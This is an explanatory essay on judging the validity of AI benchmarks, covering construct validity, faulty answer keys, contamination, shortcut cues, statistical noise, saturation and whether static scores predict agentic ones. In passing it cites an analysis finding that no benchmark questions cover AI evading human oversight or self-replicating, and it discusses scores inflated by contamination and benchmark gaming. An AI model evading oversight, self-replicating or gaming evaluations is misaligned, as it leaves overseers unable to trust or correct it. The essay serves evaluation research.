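# Static AI benchmarks and measures of agentic performance: how to judge whether they are valid

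## What the two kinds of test are, and what it means for a test to be valid

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that researchers give to different AI models to compare them. Most benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) are either static or agentic. A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions. The model answers each one in a single response, and a program scores the response against an answer key or a test. An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks in which the model uses tools to take many actions in an environment and is scored on the result. Developers publish both kinds of score when they release a model, and regulators rely on them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Validity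 concerns whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from psychological testing.

### A question with an answer key

The best-known static benchmarks use multiple choice. An item in the style of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) might read: "A woman with normal vision carries a recessive allele for colour blindness on one of her two X chromosomes, and her husband has normal vision. What is the probability that their first son is colour-blind? (A) 0, (B) 1/4, (C) 1/2, (D) 1." The correct answer is C. Option B is meant to catch test-takers who calculate the chance that any given child is a colour-blind son. The model replies with a letter, a program compares it with the correct one, and the score is the percentage of matches.

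MMLU has 15,908 such questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to advanced professional level, according to the overview in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 questions with ten options each. GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by domain experts so that a web search should not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who hold or are working towards a PhD in the relevant field score 65%, while skilled people from outside the field score 34% after spending more than half an hour per question, on average, with unrestricted web access. Developers usually report results on the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

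Guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average, so raw scores overstate how much weak test-takers know. If someone knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Under this simple assumption, the non-experts, who scored 34%, knew about 12% of the answers, and the experts, who scored 65%, knew about 53%.

### A task with an environment

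SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is a widely used test of coding agents. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, describes how it was built. It consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve open-source Python repositories (a repository is a project's code together with its history). In each case, a user reported a problem in a written "issue", someone wrote a fix, and the project's maintainers accepted it. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). It does not see the human fix or the tests that will grade its patch. Some of those tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Others already pass and must still pass afterwards, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something they check does not count.

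One of the 500 tasks comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for it. The accepted fix changed five lines. The issue included a suggested solution, but the maintainers merged a slightly different one. An agent would typically search the repository for the faulty function, open the file, reproduce the error, edit the code, run it again and submit.

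A test of this kind has more parts than a quiz:

- The task is the goal with its materials, here the issue and the instruction to resolve it.
- The environment is the place where actions take effect, here a copy of the repository on a machine that can run it.
- The tools are the actions open to the model, such as searching, viewing a file, editing and running commands.
- The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the output and repeats.
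- The grader is the test, program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded, here the hidden tests.
- The budget is the limit on steps, time, text or money, including how many attempts the agent may make.

An agentic score describes a model and a scaffold together, because changing the scaffold can change the score considerably. Brand and Denain cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. An agentic score also presupposes task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability) and outcome validity (the grader correctly determines whether the agent did the task). Brand and Denain also call SWE-bench Verified "static", but they mean that nobody updates its list of issues, not that it uses the single-response format.

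### Validity belongs to the inference

Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, whereas users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scored on one set of problems. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. They use the term "construct" for an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that a tester has to infer from performance. Reasoning and agency are also constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

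The classic account of validity is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs an argument, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Now suppose that X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These results support the anxiety interpretation and make the ambition interpretation hard to maintain, though the test itself is unchanged. Cronbach and Meehl therefore write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making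 inferences."

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, applied the idea to every sort of assessment, including work samples and realistic simulations, so it covers agentic benchmarks as well as quizzes. He named two general threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and omits important parts of the construct. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects the score. Irrelevant factors can lower scores, as when weak readers do badly on a test of subject knowledge because the wording is hard. Similarly, a language model may lose the point for a correct answer because it doesn't follow a strict output format. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores. Messick's example is a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece some of the performers have already practiced. The equivalent for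 AI is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane later made the approach more practical. He proposed writing out the intended interpretation as a chain of inferences from the observed performance to the final conclusion, then looking for evidence on each inference. For a benchmark, the chain might run from the score on 500 tasks to the score the system would get on all tasks of that sort, then to an ability, and then to performance at work. If one inference fails, the conclusion does not follow, however good the rest of the evidence is.

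Denny Borsboom and colleagues dissented in 2004, arguing that validity is a property of the test itself. In their view, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Shepard (2016), who is sceptical of their appeal to simplicity, takes their chief argument to be a demand for a theory of how test-takers arrive at their responses, rather than correlations alone. That demand is reasonable for AI, since a model and a student may reach the same answer in very different ways. But the inference view is more useful to someone who has a published score and wants to know what they can conclude from it.

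### The kinds of evidence

| Kind | What it concerns | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How well the items cover the construct | A test of "tool use" that checks only whether calls to a programming interface succeed covers a small part of tool use |
| Predictive | How well the score forecasts a later or outside result that matters | Engineers accept more patches from the models that scored higher on a coding test |
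| Convergent | Agreement with other measures of the same construct | Models that do well on one mathematics test also do well on another by different authors |
| Discriminant | Independence from measures of other things | Scores on a reasoning test do not simply follow scores on a test of memorised facts |
| Reliability | Agreement of the measurement with itself on repetition | An agent that fixes a bug once fixes it again in nine further runs |

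Benchmarks can have large gaps in content. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage and reliability of performance for another 31.2%. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

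Convergent evidence is easier to find for AI models than for people, so it is weaker support for a test's validity. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so two tests can correlate strongly without measuring the same specific ability. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the "capabilities" standard factor models extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Validating a test for AI models therefore has to rely more on discriminant evidence, which can show whether the test also correlates strongly with tests of different abilities.

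In classical test theory, an observed score *X* is the sum of a stable true score *T* and a random error *E*. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, Var(*T*)/Var(*X*). A measurement that is mostly error supports no interpretation, but high reliability is not enough for validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while missing much of its construct. Caban gives an example from agentic benchmarks, some of which use a second model to play the customer whom the agent serves. If that simulated customer behaves unlike real ones, a panel of judges may agree perfectly about how the agent did in a conversation that doesn't represent real ones.

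### Writing the claim down

Validity is a property of an inference, so someone must state the inference before an audit can begin. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the procedure to three questions: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The claim is often implicit in a label. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of Anthropic presenting GPQA in 2024 as a measure of graduate-level reasoning and SWE-bench as a measure of agentic coding. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so describing its score as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning" is already an interpretation.

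*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Salaudeen and colleagues also distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (such as accuracy on the problems in a given textbook), from a construct, which a tester cannot. A claim needs more evidence the further its subject is from what the tester measured.

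Suppose that a model answers 178 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, or 90%. People might draw at least three conclusions.

The claim "the model answers these questions" describes only what was measured, so it needs little more support than a correct answer key and a repeat run or two. Even contamination does not refute it, since a model that has memorised the answers does answer the questions. But hardly anyone wants to make a claim that narrow. If the claim is that the model "answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry", the 198 items are a sample, and the claim needs evidence that they cover those fields fairly and that the model does as well on fresh questions. If the claim drops the words "multiple-choice", somebody also has to test the model without showing it the answer options.

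The claim that *the model has the ability to reason scientifically* is about a construct, so it needs convergent and discriminant evidence as well as good coverage. The score should agree with other measures of scientific reasoning and should not merely reflect recall or model size. It should also stay about the same when questions change in ways irrelevant to reasoning. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Experts outscore non-experts on GPQA, which is evidence that people need specialised knowledge to answer its questions. This gap is weaker evidence about models, which have read far more than any non-expert and may not need to reason where a person would.

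The natural support for the claim that a model can do a research chemist's job is predictive evidence that, across a range of models, those with higher scores do the work better. One model with one score cannot show that. Neither can a group of models that all score about 90%, because scores that vary so little can hardly show a correlation with performance at work.

The job claim can be established before the ability claim is settled. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the score on the block test predicts something the employer does care about. If GPQA scores reliably predicted useful work in a laboratory, a laboratory could use them to choose a model even while people disagreed about whether the model reasons. But the correlation may fail when the models or the work change, and without some account of the underlying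 ability, nobody can predict when.

An agentic benchmark is closer to the job because its tasks are samples of work. This strengthens the content evidence, but only for the part of the job that the tasks sample. Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and five repositories supply over 80%. Annotators estimated that 39% of the fixes would take under 15 minutes, 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. They do not extend this conclusion to software engineering as a whole, which includes designing systems, building new features and working from vague requests in private code the model has never seen. A company that wants an agent to take over such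 work would need results from tasks of that kind, or a record of how well SWE-bench scores have predicted those results.

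## Auditing a static benchmark

Auditing a static benchmark involves checking seven things: whether the construct was defined, whether the items cover that construct and nothing else, whether the answer key is right, whether the model has seen the items before, whether it can score by shortcuts, whether differences between models are larger than noise, and whether the top models have saturated the test (score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them). It makes sense to check them in that order because error bars, for example, are of little use for a score computed from a wrong answer key.

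Bean and colleagues measured how often benchmark authors deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model reduced them to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One reviewer coded each paper on 21 points about its definitions, tasks, metrics and claims, and a second mapped the answers onto a short list of options to make them countable. Two reviewers each coded the same random 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate at 0.524 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages below mean little. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release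 without peer review.

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any sub-components separately.
2. Measure only the phenomenon, controlling for unrelated demands such as a strict output format.
3. Build a representative set of items, check their quality, and include variations that are known to trip up language models.
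4. Acknowledge the limitations of any reused dataset and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination with detection tests and a held-out set of items.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report sample size and uncertainty.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether failures come from the phenomenon or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity, including the choice of task and metric.

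In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 publications (about 100 in the February 2025 preprint) that focus on the shortcomings of benchmarks. They started with one well-known critique, followed citations in both directions, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming. Because they collected only criticism, their review helps identify what can go wrong but provides little evidence of how often it does.

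### The construct

In Bean and colleagues' sample, 78.2% of the papers define what they measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% concern phenomena whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness". Authors can still use a disputed term if they state which sense they mean. Sometimes it is easier to state what the term excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning.

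A practical way to check a benchmark's definition of what it measures is to try using it to decide whether a new question belongs in the test. Eriksson and colleagues describe an analysis of four fairness benchmarks that left "stereotype" and "offensive language" unspecified, which led to items with logical faults and conflicting interpretations. By contrast, the paper on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, states both the task and the phenomenon, and acknowledges that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues would also measure the two skills separately. This advice applies to many benchmarks, because 61.2% of those they reviewed target a phenomenon with several parts.

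### The items

Benchmark authors often choose items because they are easy to get. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on this convenience sampling and another 27.0% used it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. The source of the items can restrict a test in ways its authors don't notice. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

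Comparing the items with what users need also reveals gaps. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of the tasks clinicians wanted AI to do, which found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested ones.

To check that a benchmark measures nothing else besides the intended ability, an auditor lists the other abilities its items require and tests them separately. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 21.1% require structured output, such as a particular data format. If a model fails to produce the format even when the content is trivial, its low score on the real items partly reflects poor formatting. GSM8K has a similar problem with arithmetic. The model in the original paper had a calculator, but the benchmark does not include one, so results depend on each tester's set-up. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates.

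### Ability, model size and error

Checking items one by one cannot show whether a whole test measures a specific ability or just general capability. Eriksson and colleagues report that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress in safety. Kearns tried to separate specific abilities from general capability statistically, using the results of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic tasks.

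Psychologists usually analyse such a table with a latent factor model, which explains the scores by a few unobserved abilities plus an error for each subtask. It contains no term for model size. Computer scientists have used scaling laws, which do relate performance to size, but the version Kearns examined compresses the scores in a way that leaves no room for error specific to a subtask. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two in two steps:

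- *θ* = *w* log *n* + *ε*. A model's abilities *θ* depend on its number of parameters *n*. The weights *w* say how fast each ability grows with size, and *ε* is the part of a model's ability that size does not explain.
- *b* = *Lθ* + *e*. Its scores *b* depend on those abilities. The loadings *L* say how heavily each subtask draws on each ability, and *e* is measurement error, such as the effect of an oddly worded instruction.

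Kearns calculates the scores *b* by converting each raw score *s* to log[(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)], where *c* is the guessing rate (the full formula also shifts and rescales the result). This straightens the S-shaped curve that performance tends to follow as models grow, starting from the level of random guessing. On a subtask with two options, a raw score of 75% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 2.2.

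In the first of two experiments, Kearns compared how well different statistical models fitted the data with five abilities. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share, and it tracked the size of the AI models. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They correspond roughly to simple parsing and counting, reasoning with some grasp of meaning, and keeping track of a changing situation over several steps. The structured model also did better on two standard indices that reward fit and penalise complexity.

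The second experiment tested prediction. Kearns held out one subtask at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to predict the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the scaling-law method and 3.561 for size alone.

These results are promising but weaker than they first look. The difference between 1.156 and 1.473 is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. In the first experiment, a version with straightened scores but no size term produced almost the same split between factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the straightening seems to have done more than the size term to break up the dominant factor. All three large factors still correlate with size. The data also come from one family of multiple-choice tasks.

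The same thesis includes a simpler calculation that is easier to reuse. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. If two "reasoning" tests correlate strongly, an auditor can do the same to see how much of the correlation remains, provided the developers have published their models' sizes.

### The answer key

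In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks in their own subfields. The reviewers sorted each apparent failure into one of three classes: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a correct answer, or the question or its answer key was defective. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the key gave √6*P*/18. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader awarded zero.

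The clearest measurement of how faulty problems affect scores comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. Reviewers repaired 29 problems and dropped one, but did not change the grading procedure. After these changes, the average score of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On three other benchmarks, which use public exercises or problems of similar difficulty, reviewers attributed only four of the 152 failures they examined to the model.

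The score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions by subject experts, rose similarly, from 47.3% to 78.7%, after reviewers removed defective questions and cut the set from 202 to 116. The reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so defective questions that the model happened to pass stayed in. The corrected score is therefore probably somewhat too high.

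Such audits have a history. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) relabelled part of MMLU by hand and found a non-negligible share of errors. Researchers then looked for ways to avoid reading every question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistical irregularities in models' responses to pick out suspicious items for experts, and up to 84% of the items it flagged turned out to be invalid. The principle is easy to apply by hand:

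- List the questions that no model or only one model gets right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for a high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions and found two wrong keys.
- List the questions on which most models agree on the same "wrong" answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical questions, found 94 unsolved questions on which at least eight of twelve models agreed against the key. The auditors rejected the key or the question in 59 of these cases.
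- Add a random sample of questions that the models get right, since a wrong key can match a wrong answer.
- Have the checker answer each question before judging the key.

The medical audit used AI models as checkers and instructed one of them to defend the published answer key, so clinicians still need to confirm its verdicts.

Wrong answer keys do not always change the ranking of models. When the medical auditors removed all 125 questions they had flagged, every model's score rose by two to three points and the order stayed the same, apart from one broken tie. But on GSM8K, Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place after researchers revised the flawed questions, about 5% of the total. This is probably because strong models' scores on GSM8K differ by less than the share of flawed questions, so those questions determine the order.

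### Contamination

A date split is among the most direct tests for contamination. The auditor compares a model's scores on questions published before its training data ends with its scores on questions published afterward. Eriksson and colleagues describe an early case from 2023, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems in the easy category from before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. Even if the later problems were a little harder, that could hardly explain a fall to zero.

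Similar findings followed for other models and tests, but a study from October 2024 found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 models. If nobody knows the dates, an auditor can write new questions of the same type and difficulty. When researchers did this for GSM8K, models scored significantly lower on the new questions, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably inflated GSM8K scores over time. Agentic tests built from public code, such as SWE-bench Verified, are also at risk of contamination.

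Benchmark authors can also plant a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and filter it out of training data, though this depends on the developers' cooperation. Holding questions back gives stronger protection, but makes it harder to check the answer key independently. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions of CritPt, one of their six benchmarks, and had to derive their own.

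A popular benchmark becomes less useful even if its questions never leak, because researchers keep the training methods that raise its score. Over time, these methods improve the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

### Shortcuts

A model can also score well on questions it has never seen by using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Eriksson and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but was really detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung also showed a drain. When those images were removed, the classifier's performance dropped by over 20%.

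Validity depends on whether a useful cue will still be there when people rely on the system, even if noticing the cue is itself a sign of intelligence, as Eriksson and colleagues concede. A patient with a chest drain has already been diagnosed, so this cue is missing in the undiagnosed patients for whom a detector would be useful.

In text benchmarks, the answer options are a common source of cues. A model can substitute each option into an equation instead of solving it, or pick the option whose style differs from the others. The auditor can test for this with two checks that take little effort. One is to show the model the options without the question, where any score well above chance points to a cue. The other is to remove the options and ask the model to write its own answer.

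Another check is to change a detail in a familiar question so that its answer changes, because a model that simply gives the well-known answer would be marked correct on the original. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) classified the wrong answers that 18 recent models gave to simple questions. In 8% of them, the model missed the changed detail and either answered the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

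### Noise

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, although the basic calculation is short. A model that answers 450 of 500 questions correctly scores 90%. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 2.6 points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind plausibly lies between 87.4% and 92.6%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions.

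Suppose a second model scores 92%. If the two models had taken separate tests, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points. Because they answered the same questions, it is better to count the questions on which they disagree. If the second model alone is right on 20 and the first alone is right on 10, the difference is 10 questions, or 2 points, with a standard error of roughly √(20 + 10)/500, or 1.1 points. The interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points. It includes zero, so the evidence for a real difference falls just short of the usual standard.

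Wrong answer keys add an error that more questions will not reduce. If 3% of the keys in a 500-question benchmark are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly disagrees with 15 keys and scores 97%, so the highest meaningful score is near 97%. A model that scores 99% must have matched at least ten wrong keys, which suggests contamination. The model with 450 matches answered between 435 and 450 of the 485 sound questions correctly, or 89.7% to 92.8%. The distortion is much worse near the ceiling, where a model that scores 95% has 25 apparent errors, as many as 15 of which may come from wrong keys.

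Overlap between questions and variation between runs also add noise to a score, and both are easy to overlook. Variants of one question provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, so Kelly and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole families of variants. A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, which found that no more than ten had repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

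### Saturation

When the best models all score just below the maximum, most of the remaining variation in their scores comes from noise and wrong answer keys. The Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of Kearns's data, stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its six benchmarks had become obsolete. Ansari and colleagues judge the closed-ended physics tests to be close to saturation too, with corrected averages of 84.8% to 94.6% on the three benchmarks outside the expert-written group.

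The usual response is to write harder questions, but these are also harder to check because fewer people can answer them. HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes per question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, which reports an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. A later and broader audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. In June 2026, the maintainers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Together these were 42% of the original 350, by the count on systems-analysis.ru.

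Kelly and colleagues kept the questions easy and made the scoring stricter. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions on tasks such as counting objects in a picture, following an arrow or reordering a string of letters. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that need the same skill. A seed qualified if at least one model on a test panel failed it and at least three of four people solved it. Even these simple questions needed a lot of checking. Of the 251 families that met this standard, the team discarded 115 for ambiguity, wrong answer keys or variants unfaithful to the seed.

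Each model answered every question six times. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on the usual metric, the share of single attempts that succeed. The stricter metric is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, 16 successes in all. If *c* of the six attempts at a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Five correct attempts out of six give 5/15, so one wrong attempt lowers that question's score to a third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores. The same five models scored 80.5% to 92.4% on this metric, with an average of 86%.

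The stricter metric widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on whole families. Some widening is inevitable because one failure in 16 attempts fails the whole family. If the top five models failed each attempt independently at their average rate of about 3%, they would score around 60%. They score much higher because they fail repeatedly on the same questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model never answers correctly and half from questions it answers correctly only some of the time. About 73% of wrong answers are errors of visual perception.

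Auditors should also recheck the answer key for any question that nearly every model fails. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Kelly and colleagues had checked that family by hand and found its answer unambiguous, but they acknowledge that a few defects may remain.

The 86% comes from questions chosen because models had failed them, so it does not estimate reliability in everyday use. It also does not show that people are more consistent, because the human raters were not asked to repeat the questions or try the variants. Individual raters working without tools got 90.8% of the final seed questions right on a single attempt, which is below the top models.

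### The case for static tests

Despite these faults, static tests are hard to replace, partly because they cost relatively little to run. Developers can use them for regular feedback throughout a model's development, as Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge. Some are expensive, however, and the same researchers cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. When questions are cheap, researchers can also repeat them many times. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 responses for their main comparison, enough to distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that does it inconsistently.

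Static tests also make models easier to compare. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran 4,576 models through the same public software on the same questions. Humanity's First Exam uses single responses without tools so that its results reflect the model rather than the software around it. The settings still have to match. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score falls from 92.4% to 74.3% at low reasoning effort.

Kearns points out that most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can reproduce and verify results. An auditor who has the questions, answer keys and model responses can correct a faulty key and rescore the responses without running the models again. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who works on finding flawed questions, told Stanford University (2025) that benchmarks "serve a real public good" but need more scrutiny as their importance grows.

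## Do static scores predict agentic performance?

Agentic benchmarks cost far more to run than static ones, so developers would like to know whether they can use a static score instead. Published studies seem to disagree. One predicts agentic scores to within a few points from 100 static questions, while two others find little connection between static and agentic scores. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared different models and used different static scores.

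### Predicting agentic scores from 100 questions

The most encouraging results are those of Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. They took 14 recent models and four agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include images such as screenshots; SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. They also scored the models on 19 non-agentic benchmarks, which gave them a table with 14 rows, one per model, and 44,238 columns, one per question. For each agentic benchmark, their method picks 100 of these questions and turns a model's answers into a predicted score:

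1. For each question, calculate the rank correlation between the models' scores on it and their scores on the agentic benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.
2. Fill part of the list with the questions that have the strongest correlations, whether positive or negative.
3. Fill the rest with questions that combine a strong correlation with high "leverage". A technique called singular value decomposition condenses the table into a few patterns that recur across many questions, and a question's leverage is its weight in those patterns.
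4. For each part of the list, fit a linear regression that predicts the agentic score from the models' answers. The final prediction is λ*ŷ*₁ + (1 − λ)*ŷ*₂, where *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂ are the two regressions' predictions and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

An agentic score is uncertain because it comes from at most a few hundred tasks. Song and colleagues therefore redraw the tasks at random 300 times, with repeats allowed, and fit the regressions to all the resulting averages. To predict which of two models is better, they fit another regression to the differences between the models' answers.

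To test the method, they leave out each model in turn, choose the questions and fit the regressions with the other 13, and then predict the omitted model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
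| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

The method can save a lot of money. At the prices Song and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost about $595, while 100 static questions cost about a dollar. But evaluators must first run a set of models on both kinds of test, so the method saves money only when they have many more models or training checkpoints to screen.

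The small error on SWE-bench Verified, 2.09 points, is weak evidence that the method predicts well there. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard regression method that selects questions and fits weights in one step. Its predictions for this benchmark had a mean error of only 2.82 points, even though their rank correlation with the true scores was just 0.15. The 14 models must therefore have similar scores, so even a poor predictor can have a small error. The rank correlation of 0.67 is more informative, and it is the lowest among the four benchmarks.

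### Two studies that found little connection

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers can predict early in training how good an agent a model will become. It uses published results for a dozen models. The static scores came from base models, which have been pre-trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. The agentic scores came from the finished versions of the same models. The five static benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a test of short programming problems. The agentic benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks) and two simulations of customer service.

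Most of the correlations between static and agentic scores were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92, but all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

Agents need to handle long inputs because their instructions, tool descriptions and past actions can fill well over a hundred pages. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave ten models three static long-context tests and compared the results with the models' scores on agentic tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They report consistently weak correlations, except for a moderate one between a static test called MRCR and the reasoning tasks.

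Their method makes the connection look weaker than it is. For each pair of models, they took the absolute difference in static scores and the absolute difference in agentic scores, then correlated the two sets of differences. This ignores which model scored higher, so if one model leads by ten points on the static test and trails by ten on the agentic one, the pair counts as agreement. Absolute differences also correlate less strongly than the scores themselves. For scores that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.70 between the scores becomes about 0.45 between the absolute differences.

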